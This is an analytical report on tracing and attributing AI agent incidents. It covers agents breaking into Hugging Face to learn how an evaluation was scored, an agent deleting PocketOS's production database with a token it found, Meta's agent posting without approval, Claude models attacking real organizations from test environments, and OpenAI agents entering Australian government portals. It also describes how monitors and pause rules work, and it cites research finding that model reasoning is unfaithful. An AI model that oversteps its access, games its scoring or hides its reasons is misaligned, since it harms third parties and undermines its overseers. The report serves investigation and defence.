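These different records led to different conclusions about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that learning how the scoring worked seemed to be a stronger motive. Agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. Hugging Face's inference was sensible, since its records could show which files the agents looked for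 but not necessarily what they hoped to learn from them.

Some smaller details also differ. OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials with write access, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. They may have counted different things. These differences matter little for attributing the intrusion, but anyone deciding whose accounts to protect would need the full list of exposed credentials.

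### OpenAI's changes to monitoring and alerting

On 26 August, OpenAI published plans to give all its research environments the same basic monitoring of identities, network traffic and the systems that control those environments. More sensors on individual machines would look for unusual activity and attempts to gain extra permissions. OpenAI is also adding tripwires (decoys that ordinary work should never touch) and automated programs that regularly test whether the controls work. New tools would let responders find and stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

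The largest change is in how OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning. Before the incident, it used language models to check reasoning and actions in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, the requirement also covers tool use outside training and evaluation.

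The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to find this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so testing it on the same incident probably overestimates how well it would detect a different one.

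The 30-minute pause rule may matter more than the additional alerts. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and this alert came from a security tool, so the deadline would have to apply to security alerts too.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June. The responders understood what the agents were doing and still let them continue, so they might have classed the alert as a false alarm. The plan's escalation rules, which OpenAI is still writing, address this problem more directly. They will set out when staff must escalate an incident, including unauthorized coordination between agents or runs. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Under such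 rules, the observation in late May should have reached the people who handled the outage.

OpenAI also blocked its research sandboxes from the package server and then removed the server from that environment, which closes this channel. OpenAI doesn't say in its published plan whether each run will have its own identity on the remaining shared services.

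## What a trace can and cannot establish

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI had good evidence that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, but didn't yet know which agents had run which commands, or why. Some claims about a command are much harder to establish than others. In the upload example, where Dana's agent ran `publish.sh` and a customer list ended up outside the company, an investigator might want to establish five claims.

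| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The command ran | A process record with arguments and exit code, or the outside service's log | A blocked call, a false transcript, lost records |
| It came from this workspace | Host, container and run identifiers that match at the right time | A stolen or shared credential, a reused address, missing records |
| The agent issued it | A matching tool call, and a process that the harness started | A person at the same terminal, another program under the same account |
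| A given input led to it | The input reached the model first, and repeated runs without it rarely produce the command | Injected instructions elsewhere, another input that was enough by itself, a missing transcript |
| The agent or its user intended the result | Reasoning and messages from before the command | Reasoning that omits the real cause, or no knowledge of the result |

A mistake about an early claim usually carries over to later ones, since an investigator who picks the wrong workspace will then read the wrong transcript. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore gives an audit opinion the grade of the weakest record it depends on. That rule suits a chain in which every record is necessary, but it would be too strict for independent records that support the same link, like the credentials and the storage account that connected OpenAI's investigation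 with Hugging Face's.

### Whether the command ran

The transcript shows what the model requested, but the harness may have refused the call or crashed before running it. An investigator therefore also needs the process record and, to confirm an upload, the file-hosting service's log.

Even a genuine record can contain too little. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a log that includes a database call but not the query or the data returned. An auditor can tell that the call happened but can't reconstruct it.

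*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) maps hashes, signatures and other mechanisms to the claims they can support, and argues that each claim needs explicit trust assumptions. For example, a signature on Dana's transcript supports the claim that nobody has changed it since it was signed, assuming that nobody else could use the signing key, but not the claim that `publish.sh` ran.

### How strongly a match points to one workspace

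Suppose a suspicious upload came from one of four workspaces on a host, each initially equally likely to be the source, and exactly one has a process record that matches the upload. The true source has a matching record 95% of the time, while any other workspace has one 5% of the time, perhaps because it ran a similar command at about the same moment. Suppose also that the matches are independent.

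Exactly one match can come about in two ways. If the matched workspace is the source, it showed its match and the three innocent workspaces showed none:

$$0.95 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.8145$$

If one of the other three is the source, it failed to match, the matched workspace matched by accident, and the remaining two showed nothing:

$$3 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.0068$$

The probability that the matched workspace is the source is therefore

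$$\frac{0.8145}{0.8145 + 0.0068} \approx 99\%$$

Now suppose that 20% of the records are missing at random. The true source shows a match only $0.8 \times 0.95 = 76\%$ of the time, and an innocent workspace $0.8 \times 0.05 = 4\%$ of the time:

$$\frac{0.76 \times 0.96^3}{0.76 \times 0.96^3 + 3 \times 0.24 \times 0.04 \times 0.96^2} \approx 96\%$$

Losing a fifth of the records does little harm here because the losses are random. But if the source had deleted its own record, the only workspace that still matched would be one that did not send the command.

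The calculation also assumes that the source is one of the four workspaces. Suppose a maintenance job on the same host is an equally likely fifth candidate and leaves no record in any workspace. If the job made the upload, the single match was an accident, which has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.0429$. Even with all the original records, the answer drops from 99% to 94%. Overlooking one possible source is therefore worse in this example than losing a fifth of the records. If the alert came from the outside service, someone using a stolen credential from another machine could also be the source.

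Investigators can go wrong even when every record is correct. *Operational Identity* examines systems whose software treats two records as belonging to different things when, under the organization's own rules, they belong to the same one. An audit log or provenance graph can be accurate and still not reveal this mismatch. Suppose the organization counts a resumed session as the same run, but the harness gives it a new identifier. Dana approves an upload before a restart, and the agent makes it afterwards. An investigator who searches by the new identifier will find the upload but not its approval.

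### Whether the agent issued the command

Neither 99% nor 96% is the probability that the agent issued the command. Suppose the matched workspace is Dana's and the investigator initially considers it equally likely that she or her agent ran the script. Either would leave the same matching record, so the match doesn't favour one over the other:

$$P(\text{Dana's workspace, and her agent}) = 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx 50\%$$

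More evidence about the workspace can't fix this, because even complete certainty about it would leave the answer at 50%. The investigator needs a record that would differ between the two cases. Suppose the transcript contains a matching tool call 95% of the time when the agent issued the command, and 1% of the time when Dana typed it, because the agent ran the same script at nearly the same moment. If the transcript does contain one, the probability that the agent issued the command becomes

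$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.01} \approx 99\%$$

and the probability of both claims together is about 98%.

The parent process can also show whether the agent or Dana ran a command, since the harness starts the agent's commands and Dana's terminal starts hers. If the harness also lets Dana run commands through it directly, its records have to mark which ones she typed. Without that mark, there is a serious possibility that a person at the same terminal ran the command instead of the agent.

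How precisely the investigator describes the agent's command also matters. The agent issued `./publish.sh`, which sent out the customer list, but the transcript does not show that the agent chose to include the list or knew it was there.

### Whether one input led to it

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents, notes that tool-level traces show which service an agent called but not whether the call was justified or fitted the user's goal. To explain a call, an investigator has to connect it to something the model read. Nian and colleagues write that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The transcript lists everything in order, but it doesn't mark which sentence the model acted on.

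*AgentTrails* (2026) is a system that infers dependencies from chronological logs and draws them as a graph. In traces from two scientific agents, it revealed dependencies that the raw logs did not show directly. But there is no benchmark with known correct answers for such graphs, so nobody knows how many of the inferred dependencies are wrong.

Some links between a command and the text that prompted it are easy to defend. Suppose a README contains a planted instruction to send the project's files to `drop.example.net`, and the agent later sends them there. If the address appears nowhere else in what the model read, it almost certainly came from that instruction. If the planted instruction were to run `publish.sh`, it would be much harder to tell whether the agent ran the script because of the README or because Dana had asked it to publish the documentation.

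*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that harnesses keep transcripts but don't necessarily tie them to what the session changed. It proposes a record that links an agent's session to the commit (a saved set of code changes) that the session affected. Without such a link, an investigator may have the right transcript but be unable to identify it.

### Repeated runs with one input removed

A more direct test is to run the agent again without the suspect input. One rerun proves little, because the agent can act differently on the same request. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in replays. The investigator has to run the agent many times both with and without the input and compare how often the action occurs.

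Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define the comparison formally. They measure the causal contribution of a party $p$, such as the developer of a tool, to a harmful event $\omega$ in a run $\tau$:

$$\kappa(p,\omega,\tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

Here $\tau_{-p}$ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralized and everything else kept the same as far as possible. Hu and colleagues call $\kappa$ a theoretical anchor that no one observes directly, but replays and controlled removals can approximate it. The same comparison also works for a single input.

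Suppose investigators repeat the README case 50 times with the planted sentence and 50 times without it, in a sealed sandbox with an imitation of the outside service. The agent sends the files in 30 of the first 50 runs and 2 of the second:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{30}{50} - \frac{2}{50} = 0.56$$

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.41 to 0.71.

For an investigation, it matters more whether the agent, having sent the files, would also have sent them without the sentence. If the measured rates are exact, this is true of at most $0.04/0.60 \approx 7\%$ of the runs in which the agent sent the files. The sentence was therefore necessary in at least 93% of those runs, and probably in the original run if the test conditions resemble it closely enough.

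The two measures can differ widely. If the agent sends the files in 2% of runs with the sentence and never without it, $\kappa$ is only 0.02, but the sentence was necessary in every run where the agent sent them. A small $\kappa$ therefore doesn't justify dismissing an input.

$\kappa$ can also miss a real cause. Suppose the README and a bug report both contain the planted request, and either is enough to make the agent comply 60% of the time. Removing just one leaves the rate at 60%, so $\kappa$ is zero for both. Hu and colleagues state that $\kappa$ is positive exactly when a party contributed, which isn't true here. An investigator should also remove suspect inputs together.

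Where the run restarts also affects the answer. Starting from Dana's original request includes the chance that the agent never opens the README. Starting just before the upload excludes that chance but keeps any plans the model wrote after reading the planted sentence, so removing only the sentence would underestimate its effect.

Vispute and Kadam propose replaying recorded tool results to a model so that a test needs no access to live systems. This works until the agent makes a call that the original run didn't make. The investigator then has to supply a plausible result, which may change what the agent does. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time of the replay, and a replay on a newer model can only show how the newer model behaves.

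### Recorded reasoning as evidence of motive

An investigator needs to know whether the agent was pursuing the harmful result, accepted it as a side effect or had no information about it, because each calls for a different remedy. Answering this doesn't require settling whether a model has intentions in the human sense. Many models write out reasoning before they act, and that text is the most direct evidence available.

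Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may give a coherent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision. It may also give plausible but empty reasons because the record has a field for them, and prompting it for more reasoning may only make the explanation longer. They don't measure these risks.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer to a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These rates may not carry over to the July 2026 incidents, because the models involved were much newer and a break-in requires more planning than a quiz question. But the experiment shows that an input can change a model's output without appearing in its reasoning. If an agent's reasoning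 never mentions the planted sentence in the README, that is only weak evidence that the sentence had no effect.

A specific statement made before the action is better evidence. Suppose an agent writes that the user asked it not to publish anything, then looks for a way to publish. The restriction was evidently in the text the agent was working from, so it is hard to argue that it lacked the information. The statement still doesn't prove that the agent's stated reason for publishing was the real one.

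Conclusions about an agent's motive also depend on whether investigators can read its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, reached a different view of their motive from Hugging Face, which had no access to it.

Investigators can compare an agent's stated reasons with what it did. Vispute and Kadam suggest looking at whether agents that report ruling out a network-name problem ran the relevant checks. A mismatch shows that the report is unreliable, but a match is less informative because the agent may have run the check for a different reason. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) doesn't count prompts, replies or observable actions as a record of reasoning unless the log explicitly includes the reasoning.

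If Dana had asked the agent to publish everything in `notes`, knowing that it contained the customer list, her message would be good evidence that she intended to publish the list. A request to publish the documentation doesn't show that intent, and neither does approving a prompt that displayed only `./publish.sh`. The investigator also has to rule out the possibility that someone else was using her login.

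### The agent's explanation at PocketOS

People often ask an agent afterwards why it did something. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports a case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When the agent encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, and did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. The token allowed every Railway operation, including deletion, and there was no confirmation step. PocketOS lost its production database and the backups on the volume within nine seconds.

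TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane later asked the agent to explain itself. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Some parts of this reply deserve more trust than others, though many readers took it as a confession.

An investigator can check some of the agent's account against the transcript. The agent's statement that "you never asked me to delete anything" is true if none of Crane's messages contains such a request. If the agent hadn't read Railway's documentation, as it said, the transcript should contain no tool call that opened the documentation.

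The agent confessed to breaking its rules and quoted two, but the wording of only one could apply. That rule told it never to guess, and the agent broke it if its account of guessing is true. The other forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. The agent reasonably argued that deleting a volume through Railway was far worse than anything the git rule mentioned, but the deletion wasn't a git command, so the rule's text doesn't cover it. The deletion was unauthorized because it went outside the task, and an investigator should be able to conclude that without the confession.

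The model's claim that it guessed is the hardest to verify. The model answered Crane's question from the conversation so far, which by then presumably included the damage and his reaction. It had no separate memory of its earlier computation, so any reader of the same conversation could have written a similar explanation. Reasoning from before the deletion that described the volume as belonging to staging would support the claim much better.

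The security specialists Alger quotes disagree about what the agent's explanation means. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace says that the agent intentionally disregarded its instructions, while Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio says that it guessed wrong. The explanation fits both readings because in it the agent admits to breaking rules and to not understanding the consequences. Crane blamed "systemic failures", and the record of what the token could do supports him whichever reading is correct.

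An agent's after-the-fact explanation can still be a useful lead, because it may mention a file or rule the investigator hadn't thought to look for. The investigator should save the original session first and ask the question in a copy, because the question and answer would otherwise become part of the conversation the agent continues from.

### Causing, issuing and being responsible

A trace can correctly identify the source of a command and still leave the main question unanswered, as a 2026 incident at Meta shows. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it inadvertently exposed sensitive company and user data to colleagues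 without permission to view it. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that the exposure lasted about two hours and that Meta gave it the second-highest severity level. A Meta spokesperson said that nobody mishandled user data.

The agent posted the advice, and the employee made the change that exposed the data. An access log that records the employee as making the change would therefore be correct. In a report by The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the spokesperson, Clayton, says that the agent took no technical action beyond posting the advice.

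The post still seems to have been a cause of the exposure, since the employee acted on its advice. A trace that follows only processes and files would miss this link because it depends on a person having read a web page. The employee's reply in the forum thread could provide evidence of the link.

Neither fact establishes who was responsible. The spokesperson also said that the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a disclaimer and the employee's reply. That suggests the employee should have been careful. But someone at Meta built or configured a tool that could post without approval, and the engineer chose to use it. It isn't clear whether the engineer meant to publish the answer. If the engineer did, the agent exceeded its permission by posting without approval, but the engineer might have posted the same bad advice.

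Hu and colleagues propose a way to turn such facts into shares of responsibility. A party's share is

$$\rho(p,\omega) \propto \kappa(p,\omega,\tau) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\omega \in C_p]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm and 0 otherwise. Whatever the individual parties don't bear goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as regulators or standards bodies, so that all the shares add up to 1.

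At Meta, removing any one of the engineer's request, the tool's ability to post or the employee's change would probably have prevented the exposure, so all three parties would have a $\kappa$ close to 1. The outcome then depends almost entirely on someone's judgment of what each could have foreseen. The formula also doesn't fix the size of the shares. If all three could have foreseen the harm, each might get a third, or each might get a tenth with the remaining 70% going to institutions. Both satisfy the stated conditions, because the institutional share is whatever remains. The formula can still help to organize an inquiry, because it separates causation from foreseeability.

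### Whether component logs are enough

An organization might reasonably keep good logs for each component and join them when something goes wrong, as Lena did to trace her alert. Each team understands its own log, a fault in one system doesn't corrupt the others, and nobody has to maintain a central graph full of prompts and personal data. If most alerts concern a single agent in a single workspace, a larger system may not be worth building.

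Hu and colleagues argue that such records are too coarse to assign responsibility when harm comes from a combination of parts. In their example, an agent uses several skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and tools. Each skill passes its safety review, but together they break a regulation, and no record shows how. Hu and colleagues want provenance to cover design, engineering, deployment and the longer-term effects on users. They also want it to include a measure of each party's contribution, linked to verified records, and to be available early enough for someone to intervene.

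This argument is partly convincing. A command log would not show that one OpenAI team had seen the message board in late May, but that fact matters when judging the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. Responsibility depends on what people knew, which tests they ran and what they told one another, and much of that happens before a run starts.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion that provenance across the whole life cycle is necessary. In its experiments, monitors read the first part of a run on four agent benchmarks and predicted whether the run would fail. They did much better than both chance and a language model without special training, but the experiments did not measure how much each party contributed to a failure.

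The paper's example incident is also a benchmark run, not a case where anyone suffered harm. An agent in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, types an unsuitable search query, which the monitor associates with a failure risk of 0.51. Hu and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to a skill developer for failing to specify limits on searching, and part to a platform operator because the agent moved to an outside search engine. The monitor's output doesn't establish either failure. That would require the developer's specification and the operator's rules, and the example includes neither.

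Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that full provenance is costly and favours large companies. They answer that a lack of trust, not a lack of provenance, holds back the use of agents, and they compare this with public attitudes to self-driving cars. That might justify the cost, but it doesn't show that the cost is low or that smaller companies could afford it.

Nian and colleagues offer a more practical test, which is whether the records support a definite verdict. Their verdict has five parts:

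$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

A verdict on an agent's action covers the action $s$, its context $c$, whether it complied with a stated policy $\nu$, the responsible component or chain $r$, and the protection of the records $\sigma$. If a required part is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. When software can check the policy, the result may be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". For example, a policy may require prior approval for uploads when the harness doesn't record approvals. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field of this kind leaves the policy undecidable, no matter how many other events the log contains.

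They illustrate the need for context with an agent that emails customer data. A policy check blocks its first message, so it changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log of the final email alone can't show whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. A good run-level transcript could supply this context without a record of the agent's whole life cycle.

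Aegis, a gateway that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records, provides evidence that such records are practical. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The delay is negligible, but the attack set is too small and too carefully chosen to predict performance against new attacks. Aegis only partly supports claims about responsibility because it records the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation. Zhao extends the framework to broader claims about agents but leaves responsibility across delegating agents to future work.

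When the logs are gone, the text that agents produced may still allow some attribution. Nian and colleagues describe a method that embeds a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can later detect. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. When the researchers stripped all agent identifiers, an agent-level score fell to 22–24%, against 0–4% for other methods. Investigators might use such a result to decide which agent's files to examine first, but it is far too weak to identify the source of a command. The method also has to be in place before the incident, and it can't show what a command did or whether anyone had permitted it.

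## Searching old logs for incidents nobody noticed

Most of the traces described so far began with an alert or a victim who noticed something. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went back through old records and found break-ins by their own agents that had set off no alert and that no victim had noticed.

### The procedure

1. Write down what counts as an incident.
2. List the runs that took place and mark which ones still have records.
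3. Filter those runs by destination or action.
4. Have a language model read the runs that remain and rank them.
5. Have people read the highest-ranked runs and confirm or reject each one.
6. Notify everyone affected.

The definition of an unnoticed incident matters because some staff may know about behaviour that never reaches the security team's records. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents began writing to a public wiki on 24 May, and that a moderator started deleting their pages in June. Visits from OpenAI's own network, which looked like a person browsing, began on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. So somebody at OpenAI probably knew about the pages by then. But OpenAI says it had filed the behaviour under research instead of security, so a search of the security team's incident records might have found nothing.

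Each later step can also lose incidents.

| Step | What it can lose | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving records | Runs with deleted or incomplete transcripts | Search network logs, and report these runs as unsearched |
| Destination filter | Misuse of a permitted destination, such as a shared package server | Add a filter for unusual actions there |
| Action filter | Actions hidden inside a script | Search process records as well as transcripts |
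| Ranking by a model | Runs in which the agent gives a harmless explanation | Ask about specific actions, and sample the low-ranked runs |
| Confirmation by people | Attacks that look like assigned work | Give readers the task's permitted targets |
| Notification | Victims nobody has identified, or messages nobody opens | Trace effects beyond the first target, and telephone |

The losses multiply. Suppose the organization with 2,000 agents searches 10 million runs, which is 250 days of work at 40,000 runs a day. Records survive for 90% of the incidents, the filters keep 90% of those, the model ranks 80% of the rest high enough for someone to read, and readers recognize 95% of what they see:

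$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \approx 62\%$$

If the search confirms 12 incidents, the true number is probably closer to 20. None of the steps looks especially bad in isolation.

People have to confirm the model's findings because its ranking only suggests which transcripts to check. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for its live monitoring service, warns that a flag doesn't establish that an agent went against its instructions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. The same caution applies to a model reading old transcripts.

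### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched for cases in which its model, Claude, had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs contained a break-in at a real organization. Four of these affected the same one, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

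On Thursday 23 July, the first day of the review, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have accessed the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It identified the three incidents the next day. Even at one minute each, reading all the transcripts would have taken 2,350 hours, so software must have done most of the sorting, though Anthropic doesn't describe how.

Internet access was a good thing to search for because a sealed test should produce almost no harmless traffic to the outside, which leaves little to read. In all three incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. But the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose evaluation environment was involved.

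| Model | Runs | What it did | What it concluded about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognized that the system was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that the target was real, and stopped |

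The last column matters for the ranking step. A model that looks for runs in which the agent realizes its target is real should find those by Opus 4.7 and the research model, but it might rank the Mythos 5 run lower. Early in that run, Claude reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A ranking model that accepted this conclusion would pass over the run, while a search for uploads to a public package registry would catch it whatever Claude believed.

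That run also shows how hard it can be to identify the victims. A security company's scanner automatically downloaded and ran the package Claude had published, and Claude then used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. Claude didn't know the company existed when it published the package, so a list of Claude's intended targets would have omitted it. Anthropic told the registry what to look for, but doesn't say who owned the other 14 systems that ran the package.

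The earliest incidents date to April, so by 24 July they had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it reached had not detected anything.

Anthropic found three incidents, but the true number could be higher. The search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, not ordinary training runs or employees' agents, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many incidents its method would miss. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. A second search by people who didn't design the first would be a useful check.

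### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to report the Medicare incident than Anthropic took to report its three incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The portal involved belongs to Services Australia, a government agency, and publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

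| Time in Canberra | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal (18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2:12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

OpenAI found the incident within 54 days, then took at least 29 more days to notify the agency. Anthropic took three days to go from discovery to notification. OpenAI's search was far larger, covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its staff may have had many cases to check at once. That could explain some of the delay, but a finding that an agent had got into a government server should have been handled first.

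The records showed that somebody had given the agent an ordinary research task on medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file that it read back. A filter for hacking tasks would have missed this run because nothing in the assignment concerned security. The refusals and the file written to a government server are much better search targets.

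OpenAI also told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. A transcript can support that statement if it contains everything the server sent back. The defence minister also provided independent support, saying that the site held aggregated data, with no individual claims or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

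OpenAI sent the notice to an address for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability", which sounds like a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. Nobody opened the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after it was sent. Such a notice should begin by saying that unauthorized access has already happened. It should give the times and source addresses so that the recipient can search its own logs, which may show effects that the agent's transcript doesn't. Someone should also phone to check that the notice arrived. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would examine why.

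### OpenAI's wider review

The Medicare case came out of a much larger search. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems filter the records for possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. If all the money went on the processors, they would cost

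$$\frac{\$500{,}000}{7{,}000 \times 24} \approx \$3 \text{ per hour each}$$

which is plausible as the price of computing time alone, so the figure may include little for the investigators. At that rate, a month costs about $15 million. OpenAI expects the review to take months, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026).

Some of that cost may be avoidable if the records store the whole conversation again at every step. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its 50 petabytes is repetition. Anyone planning a similar search could save money by removing duplicates before running a model on the logs.

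OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. It also sends notices when it can't tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two totals don't contradict each other, because one incident can affect several organizations and some notices may concern nothing that California would call an incident.

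*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes an OpenAI review that is working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI first notifies third parties whose security controls an agent may have bypassed or whose service it may have disrupted, and sites it affected in other harmful ways. Starting with recent months makes sense if the newest models are the most capable, but the oldest records are usually the first to expire, so an organization should suspend deletion for the whole period before it starts searching.

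Searching a month's logs once isn't enough either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that agents also got into a New South Wales government website in June and accessed non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI found this on 29 September, at least 48 days after it had documented the Medicare case, which was also from June. It informed the state after a 48-hour review, much faster than before. The site was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice. TechSpot had just reported that, apart from the Medicare portal, the agents' activity on several Australian government sites involved public information. While a search is still going on, any statement that nothing else has been found should be dated.

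### What a random sample can rule out

Reading a random sample costs much less than searching everything, but it is a poor way to look for rare incidents. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no incident. If the true share of runs with an incident is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

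$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%$$

In 10 million runs, this still allows

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10{,}000 \text{ incidents}$$

The true number could be zero, but the sample can't distinguish zero from several thousand.

This also assumes that reviewers recognize every incident they read. If they catch only 80%, each run in the sample reveals an incident with probability $0.8p$, and the bound rises to

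$$\frac{0.1\%}{0.8} = 0.125\%$$

or 12,500 incidents in 10 million runs.

Anthropic's figures show how easily a sample could have missed everything. It found six affected runs among 141,006. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 would have contained none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{3{,}000}{141{,}006}\right)^6 \approx 88\%$$

Reading more runs raises the chance of finding an incident only slowly. If 10 of the 10 million runs contain an incident, reviewers must read about 2.6 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

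Sampling is more effective when reviewers draw only from runs where incidents can happen. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million runs had internet access. If reviewers sample 3,000 of these and find no incidents, they can estimate that the group contains at most about 200, though they learn nothing about the other runs. Sampling can also check a filter. Reviewers can read a few thousand of the runs that the filter rejected, and if they find even one incident, the filter needs improvement.

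Reviewers have to choose individual runs at random. Reading every run in a few evaluations would leave them fewer tasks to learn, but they could miss incidents concentrated in the other evaluations. Four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from a single evaluation, and reviewers who skipped it would have missed all four. The formula above doesn't apply to a sample of whole evaluations. It also doesn't cover runs without records, because reviewers can't sample them.

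### Keeping transcripts and deleting users' data

All these searches depended on saved transcripts. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it might have found neither Australian case, because the Medicare entry came at most 54 days after the access and the New South Wales discovery came 91 to 120 days after. A 90-day limit would have preserved the Medicare transcript but not the New South Wales one.

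Incidents probably stay hidden even longer than these delays suggest, because an incident may never be counted if its transcript is deleted before anyone notices it. If an organization deletes all its transcripts after 90 days, every incident it finds in them will be less than 90 days old, and it could wrongly conclude that 90 days is long enough to keep them.

Old records are also useful for testing newer monitors. OpenAI did this by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

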